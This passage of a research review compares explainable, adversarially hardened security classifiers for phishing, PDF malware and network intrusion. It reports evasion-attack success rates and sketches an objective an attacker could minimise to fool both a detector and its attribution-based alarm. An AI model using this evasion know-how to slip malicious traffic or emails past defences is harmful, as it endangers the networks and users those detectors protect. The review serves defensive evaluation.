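Shreekumar and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, and it averages about one percentage point. The false alarms matter more, because a rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 of them a day on a daily stream of a million mostly legitimate PDF files. Using 20 prototypes per class instead of 10 raised accuracy on PDF files to 99.70% but made the explanations slightly less faithful, with a larger loss of faithfulness on the network data.

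XSEC gave identical explanations when the researchers reran it on the same inputs, but so did all six of the comparison methods that don't use random sampling. The result applies only to a single trained model. Retraining could produce different masks, and so different explanations for the same input.

One of their examples shows that a stable explanation can reveal a detector's weakness without fixing it. XSEC ranked the time-to-live value among its top three features in the network intrusion data. Most benign flows had a value of 31, and malicious ones were usually higher. The researchers present this as evidence that XSEC finds the features that separate the classes, though they acknowledge that the pattern is specific to the data set. The pattern resembles the shortcut that Jacobs and colleagues found in nPrintML. The sender of a packet sets its initial time-to-live value, so an attacker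 could easily imitate benign traffic. XSEC missed one malicious flow partly because its value was low.

Shreekumar and colleagues tested whether XSEC could be evaded by using gradient attacks on the features of phishing websites. With changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations per feature, the attacks succeeded about 14% to 15% of the time. At 0.3, FGSM succeeded 47% of the time and PGD 52%. Against an older prototype network, FGSM at 0.3 succeeded slightly less often (41%), but PGD succeeded much more often (84%). The researchers didn't attack the ordinary networks, so it is unclear whether XSEC is harder to evade than the detectors it would replace. They also didn't build any altered pages.

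They then tried to change the explanation while keeping the verdict. The verdict stayed the same more than 99% of the time, and XSEC's explanations changed less than LIME's. The similarity between the old and new explanations, where 1 means no change of direction, was 0.75 for XSEC and 0.13 for LIME. But LIME's explanations of phishing websites differed considerably between runs even without an attack, so some of that gap may be random variation.

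### Using attributions as an alarm

Attacks often change a detector's attributions as well as its score, so an unusual set of attributions might reveal an attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to networks of connected devices without changing the detector itself. It trains an autoencoder on the SHAP attributions of unaltered flows and, as in Kitsune, raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is high.

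Under attack, the rank of the gap between packets in the attributions rose from 33rd to second or fourth. The alarm wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered inputs. It missed 52 of 10,000 inputs altered by FGSM, none altered by PGD and 96 altered by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that changes the model's classification. An adversarially trained comparison model missed between 790 and 3,351.

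Two details make these results hard to rely on. The published attributions for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, although the alarm's results for the two attacks differ. The researchers' formula also uses only malicious flows to define normal attributions. SHAP contributions add up to the score, so flows that score low have different attributions from flows that score high. If the alarm was trained only on malicious flows, it might go off for benign traffic as well as for attacks that lower the score.

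In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) measured how much the attributions changed between the original and altered versions of an input. A defender doesn't have the original version of an attacker's traffic, and one who did could compare the two versions directly, without any attributions.

The two detectors in this study were about 96% accurate on unaltered traffic, but FGSM attacks reduced their accuracy to 61% and 51%. In a first test on 100 pairs, an alarm trained on the changes in attribution reached an AUC of 87% to 88%. On 2,000 samples, a simpler rule reached only 70% to 73%. In the first test, the researchers counted an input as adversarial only if the attack had changed the verdict, so the alarm had to separate successful attacks from failed ones, a different task from separating attacks from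 normal traffic.

### Whether an attacker can satisfy the alarm

Neither study tested an attacker who knows about the alarm. Such an attacker needs an input that the detector classifies as benign and whose attributions look normal. One way to search for it is to minimise

*f*(*x*′) + μ · *e*(*x*′)

where *f* is the detector's score, *e* is the alarm's reconstruction error and μ sets the balance between them. An attacker with full access to both networks can follow the gradient of the whole sum, or estimate it if the software that computes the attributions gets in the way.

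The attributions have to change because they must add up to a lower score, but the attacker can aim for those of an ordinary benign flow. The XSEC experiment shows that an attack can change an explanation while controlling the verdict, and Shreekumar and colleagues cite earlier attacks that produced whatever explanation the attacker wanted.

An attacker might still have to make larger changes to avoid triggering the alarm, and real traffic limits what an attacker can change. Both studies altered feature values without producing traffic, so they don't show how much harder the alarm would make evasion. Maseno and colleagues say they didn't cover attackers who take the explanations into account, and they recommend explanation-based monitoring only as a supplement to a robust detector. An operator would also have to compute attributions for every flow, including those classed as benign, because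 a successful attack raises no ordinary alert.

### A hardened email classifier with written explanations

Sajad U P (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, combined adversarial training with word-level explanations. The detector is DistilBERT, a small language model. The training software garbled about 10% of the characters in 30% of the emails, and also used the gradient to make small changes to the vectors that represent words inside the model.

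The table gives accuracy as random errors affect more of each test email.

| Training | No errors | 10% of characters | 20% of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| Gradient-based changes | 98.0% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Garbled emails | 97.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Most of the improvement was on the garbled emails. At the highest error rate, the ordinary model was less accurate than labelling every email legitimate, which would be right about 61% of the time. The training noise was added to legitimate emails as well as phishing ones, whereas in Chiper and Ionescu's experiment it was limited to phishing emails, so the model was less likely to learn to treat garbled text as a sign of phishing.

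But an email with errors in a fifth of its characters would probably fool few people. Sajad U P acknowledges that the training doesn't fully cover optimised attacks or paraphrasing, which are more serious threats. In one example, the hardened model failed to flag a polite phishing email, with an attachment, about a subscription renewal.

To explain a verdict, the software uses LIME to find the ten most influential words. It passes these words, the verdict and the detector's confidence to another small language model, Flan-T5, which writes a sentence or two. For the missed phishing email, Flan-T5 wrote that the message seemed routine and had no signs of social engineering. Flan-T5 has no access to the detector's internal calculations, so it can write a plausible justification for a wrong verdict.

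The written explanation can also hide a weakness that the word list reveals. In a sample phishing email, LIME gave "your" a weight of 0.28 in the hardened model, almost three times that of the next word, "account", but only 0.05 in the ordinary model. Legitimate emails use "your" constantly, so an auditor who saw the list would ask why it mattered so much. A reader of the summaries would instead see phrases about urgency and financial risk.

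Sajad U P also claims that hardening made the explanations more stable, based on a comparison by eye of attributions for two altered versions of one email. LIME's top words don't support this. For both the ordinary and hardened models, 12 of the 20 top words in the two altered versions were also in the original email's top ten. Thirty volunteers rated the written explanations 4.34 out of 5 for clarity, but the study didn't measure whether the explanations helped them spot phishing.

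### The designs compared

The costs in the table come from different data and measures, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Guarantee against evasion | Explanation | Measured cost | Main untested claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic detector | Complete, if no permitted change lowers a feature | Features that are enough for an alert, though the list may be long | AUC down from 89.9% to 69.0% with hand-picked features | Analysts find it easier to read |
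| ERDALT | Complete for changes covered in training, under its assumptions | Combinations of features | None compared with an ordinary network, but a simpler defence did better | It is more explainable than adversarial training |
| Evenly weighted linear model | A minimum number of changed features | Exact weights, but many small ones | Slightly lower detection | Evenness still indicates robustness when makers train for it |
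| XSEC | None | Features in the best-matching masks | About one point of accuracy, and more false alarms | It is harder to evade than an ordinary network |
| Attribution alarm | None | The detector's usual attributions | 45 false alarms per 10,000 inputs in one study | It works against an attacker who knows about it |
| Hardened email classifier | None | Influential words and a written summary | None on unaltered emails | It resists optimised attacks and paraphrasing |
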